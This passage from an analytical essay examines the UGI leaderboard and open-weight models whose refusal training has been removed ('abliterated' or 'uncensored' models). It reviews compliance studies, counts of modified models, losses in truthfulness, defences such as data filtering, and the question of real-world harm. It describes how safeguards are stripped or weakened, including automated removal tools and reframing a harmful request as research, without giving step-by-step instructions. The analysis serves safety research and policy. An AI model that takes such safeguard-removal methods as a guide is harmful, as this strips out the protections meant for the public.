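A model that scores 50 on UGI, NatInt and writing has an index of 2,730 if its W/10 is 9.1, and 3,000 if its W/10 is 10. It would need almost 10 more UGI points to make the same gain through UGI alone. The real effect of W/10 is probably larger, because W/10 also seems to count towards UGI.

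The formula penalizes models like GLM-5 especially heavily. A model with a W/10 of 0.8 gets less than a sixth of the index of a model with a W/10 of 10, even if it scores twice as high in the other three columns. This suits the index's creator, who wants models that are above all "OBEDIENT to the user". Someone who cares more about accurate answers could use W/10 to rule out models that refuse too often, then compare the rest on UGI and NatInt separately.

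## What the scores and other studies show about removing safety training

Comparing the UGI and W/10 scores of the original and modified models, both from the same edition, shows most clearly what removing safety training does. The two models' scores are hard to find together outside the leaderboard's own table, since a builder advertising a modified model has little reason to print the original's. grimjim reports in *gemma-3-12b-it-projection-abliterated* a willingness rating of 9.8 for a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 12B, which tied for first place in compliance at the time. Modification can evidently bring a model close to the top of the willingness scale, but its effect on this model's knowledge is unclear without both UGI scores.

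### The prediction about GLM-5

The most explicit claim about how removing refusals changes a model's score is a user's prediction, in *Someone should Heretic/Abliterate zai-org/GLM-5*, that it would raise GLM-5's UGI score from 54.56 to near 80. The user based this on the 0.6 correlation between UGI and W/10.

A correlation of 0.6 means that models with a higher W/10 tend to have a higher UGI score, and that the two measures share about 36% of their variance (0.6 squared). But the models differ in much more than willingness. For instance, builders may prefer to modify strong originals. The willing models would then know more because they started from stronger models, and making GLM-5 more willing would not give it that advantage.

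The scoring itself probably also creates some of the correlation, because W/10 seems to be one of four equal parts of UGI. If the four parts varied equally and were unrelated, each would still correlate with their average at 1/√4, or 0.5. If W/10 varied twice as much as each of the other three, its correlation with the average would be 0.76. A correlation of about 0.6 could therefore be expected even if willingness to answer were unrelated to knowledge.

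A correlation also doesn't say how many UGI points come with each point of W/10. That depends on how widely the two scores are spread:

UGI points per point of W/10 = correlation × (spread of UGI ÷ spread of W/10)

GLM-5 would have to gain about 2.8 UGI points for each point of W/10 to raise its UGI score from 54.56 to 80 by going from 0.8 to 10 on W/10. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation of UGI would need to be about 4.6 times that of W/10. The user gave neither standard deviation.

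The guess of 80 could still be close. Under the four-part formula, a W/10 of 10 would put GLM-5's UGI score at about 77.6 with no change in its category scores, and the average category score would only have to rise from 7.0 to 7.3 for the UGI score to reach 80. If the modification damaged the model and that average fell to 6.5, the UGI score would be about 74. I would not expect the category scores to rise much, because a model that already averages 7 out of 10 can't be withholding many answers.

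Only a test of a modified GLM-5 would settle this. Nobody in the thread gave a score for any existing modified version, and the user dismissed most of them as poor work.

### How much more modified models comply

Independent researchers have measured compliance directly. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words that builders use to advertise modified models and found 8,608 repositories (pages that each hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of these models may never have had their refusals removed.

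Sokhansanj then tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. An AI model drafted the requests and Sokhansanj edited them, avoiding well-known test sets in case builders had trained on them. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers. In a sample of 300, it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied.

The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average and the modified ones with 80.0%. The gap is about ten times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For directly harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding elderly people, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least for requests involving bias and stereotypes.

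Anyone quoting the 80.0% figure should check it against the two-page correction that Sokhansanj (2026) published on 14 January 2026. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites 74.1% from a preprint of the same study. Sokhansanj's abstract in Drexel University's catalogue still gave 80.0% after the correction, but this may only mean that nobody updated the catalogue.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, the five unmodified models were not the originals of all 20 modified ones, so some of the gap could reflect differences between model families. One of the five was also unusually permissive, at 39%, and without it the unmodified average would be about 14%. Second, some requests counted as "unsafe" because they broke Chinese rules but would be unremarkable elsewhere, such as a poem praising Tibetan independence. Neither weakness comes close to explaining the 60-point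 gap.

Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organization, got a similar result on a narrower subject. Its July 2026 pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests related to terrorism. Each request was a single message that made no attempt to trick the model. Third parties had removed the safety training from two of the models, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models are too few for a reliable average, but their rates fit the upper part of Sokhansanj's range.

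The ordinary models in the pilot were worse at refusing than Sokhansanj's five. Across all 27 models, only 57% of answers were full refusals, and in another 15% the model warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway. Changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content stayed the same. Removing safety training therefore increases compliance less than it would if the original models refused reliably.

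### How many modified models there are

10a Labs, an AI security company, counted modified models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals, whose makers had removed refusals themselves, and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary hardware. Three accounts made 52% of the copies.

Builders published more models per month with safety training removed after an automated tool for removing it came out in November 2025. The average rose from about 89 original models a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of builders grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

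The tool probably doesn't account for the whole increase. It produced about 55% of the new models, according to 10a Labs' figures. The remaining 150 or so a month, made in other ways or by unknown methods, are still well above the earlier average of 89 a month. Output had probably been growing before the tool appeared, which an average over 22 months doesn't show.

An AI classifier sorted the repositories, and 10a Labs did not check its decisions against human judgement, so the exact totals are uncertain. Repository counts are also a poor measure of use. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for all the modified models combined in the 2025 study, compared with 38.4 million for one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

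### What removal costs

Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, and the amount of damage measured depends heavily on the test. One modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which had about 216,000 downloads in 2026, scored 83.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge. The original model scored 84.4%. The difference, 0.7 points before rounding, is small enough that it could be noise.

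On TruthfulQA, however, the modified model scored lower than the original, at 51.4% compared with 58.3%. The test's questions, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body, each have a popular but false answer. These scores are from the version called MC2, where the score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers.

Most of the loss seems to come from removing refusals from this model at all, rather than from poor workmanship in the popular version, although its maker called the method crude. A more careful modification of the same original lost almost as much. In a second round of testing, the original scored 58.4%, the popular version 51.3% and the careful version 52.2%. The careful version also removed refusals more completely. It refused none of 39 test requests, while the popular version refused seven and the original refused 35.

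In 2024, Andy Arditi's team measured smaller losses on TruthfulQA for four other models, between 1.4 and 3.5 points, so the Qwen result is at the high end.

The damage can be greater when a model writes its own answers. A carefully modified Qwen stated at least one falsehood on 30.6% of 790 TruthfulQA questions, compared with 18.6% for the original. The rate rose from 42.2% to 47.7% for a version of Llama and did not rise for a version of Gemma. These figures are provisional because they come from one modified copy of each model, and the AI judge that graded the answers agreed only moderately well with human graders.

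A simple classifier that read Qwen's internal activity could tell true statements from false ones 87.3% of the time before the modification and 86.7% after it. The modified model apparently still represented the truth but had become more likely to repeat a popular mistake. Someone who picks a modified model for frank answers may therefore also get more false ones, with nothing in the model's tone to distinguish them.

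Sokhansanj concluded that builders can make models more compliant without making them less capable, because only 0.6% of the modified models' responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense. That conclusion is too optimistic, since a count of nonsense misses answers that are fluent but wrong.

### Is removal a solved problem?

Some hobbyists say safety training is easy to remove, because somebody publishes a modified version within days of most releases. Others complain that every modified model they have tried was worse than the original and still refused or produced garbage. Some also report that existing methods failed on certain recent models, at least for a while.

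The measurements offer some support to both sides. The careful Qwen modification removed every refusal in a small test, and one of the models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot complied with every request. But Sokhansanj's modified models failed to comply with a fifth of requests on average, and the popular Qwen version refused 18%. *Gemma 4 12B Unified* reports that two of the 12 modified versions contained changes so slight that rounding erased them when the finished model was saved, leaving files very close to the original.

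So a determined person can usually find or make a version that rarely refuses. The label "uncensored" doesn't guarantee that a model will be like this, so a ranking like the UGI Leaderboard is useful for choosing one.

### Knowledge a model never had

Suppressing refusals gives users access to what a model has learned, but it can't supply facts that were missing from the training data. The compliance studies don't measure what a model knows. Sokhansanj found no systematic relationship between a modified model's size and its compliance, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. But larger models generally know more, so two models can comply equally often and still differ greatly in how much they help. Tech Against Terrorism scored compliance and helpfulness separately for this reason. It counted an answer as "uplift" only if it gave the user more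 than ordinary public sources would, and a confident answer full of mistakes did not qualify. UGI combines the two in one number, which makes it more informative than a compliance rate but harder to interpret.

Developers could leave dangerous material out of a model's training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering out text related to biological weapons and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. The filtered models were not measurably worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards withstood.

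The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so a user could supply it in documents or the model could retrieve it with a search tool. Developers can't apply filtering to models they have already released. Filtering also works much better for subjects that depend on rare technical facts than for fraud or propaganda, because a model that can write good business letters already has most of the skills needed to write a phishing email.

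Another approach is to keep the knowledge but make the refusals harder to remove, for example by spreading them more widely through the model's parameters. Results so far are discouraging. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, a May 2026 paper by Kevin Kuo, Chhavi Yadav and Virginia Smith, reports that one group of defences is vulnerable to simple attacks. Size doesn't offer much protection either, as researchers have suppressed refusals in a model with a trillion parameters.

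Sokhansanj suggests that Microsoft's Phi models may resist modification, because their share of modified models fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025. But builders may have lost interest in Phi. Qwen's loss of truthfulness also raises the possibility that a developer could tie refusals so closely to useful abilities that removing the refusals would ruin those abilities. Qwen's loss was seven points on one test, which is far too small to deter builders.

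Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before they release a model, and to publish the result. It knew of no major open-weight release that had come with such a test.

### How much harm it does

Tech Against Terrorism tested the common argument that dangerous information is on the internet anyway by running equivalent web searches and grading how the models' answers differed. For 15 of the 27 models, at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons went beyond what the searches had found. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the argument, that models add nothing to what a web search finds. But a model needed only one such answer to count among the 15, and getting an answer is still far from building a working weapon.

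The terrorism researchers Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin are sceptical for a different reason. They argued in 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient but doesn't transform what they can do, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Tech Against Terrorism's director accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because a modified model on a private computer is cheap and simple, and no company can log its use or cut off access.

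There is less evidence about how often people use modified models to cause harm. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI for assistance, and these are linked to over 70 deaths. The count covers AI tools in general, so it doesn't show what modified models contributed. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended modified models. Its AI classifier labelled 411 of them (25%) explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous, because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The applications averaged about seven stars (GitHub's version of likes), which suggests that most had a small audience.

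Open-weight models also have benefits. Organizations can run them on their own machines, which helps with cost, privacy and legal compliance, and countries that will never build a leading AI company can still control their own capable systems. Few of these users need a model that will help with a weapon, but a developer who publishes a model's parameters for them also makes it available to anyone who wants to remove its refusals.

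Keeping models closed would solve only part of the problem. In the pilot, the two models ranked safest were Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The pilot also found that changing the stated purpose weakened refusals even in unmodified models. The advantage of a closed model is that its developer can later correct or withdraw it.

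The case for restricting small open-weight models looks weak to me, because their limited knowledge limits the help they can give. The case gets stronger as open-weight models approach the best closed ones, since more of the danger then comes from knowledge that only removable safety training keeps them from sharing. Developers have to weigh this before release, because copies can stay online afterward. After 10a Labs finished collecting its data, an account that had published 936 repackaged copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but other people's copies of the same models remained available.
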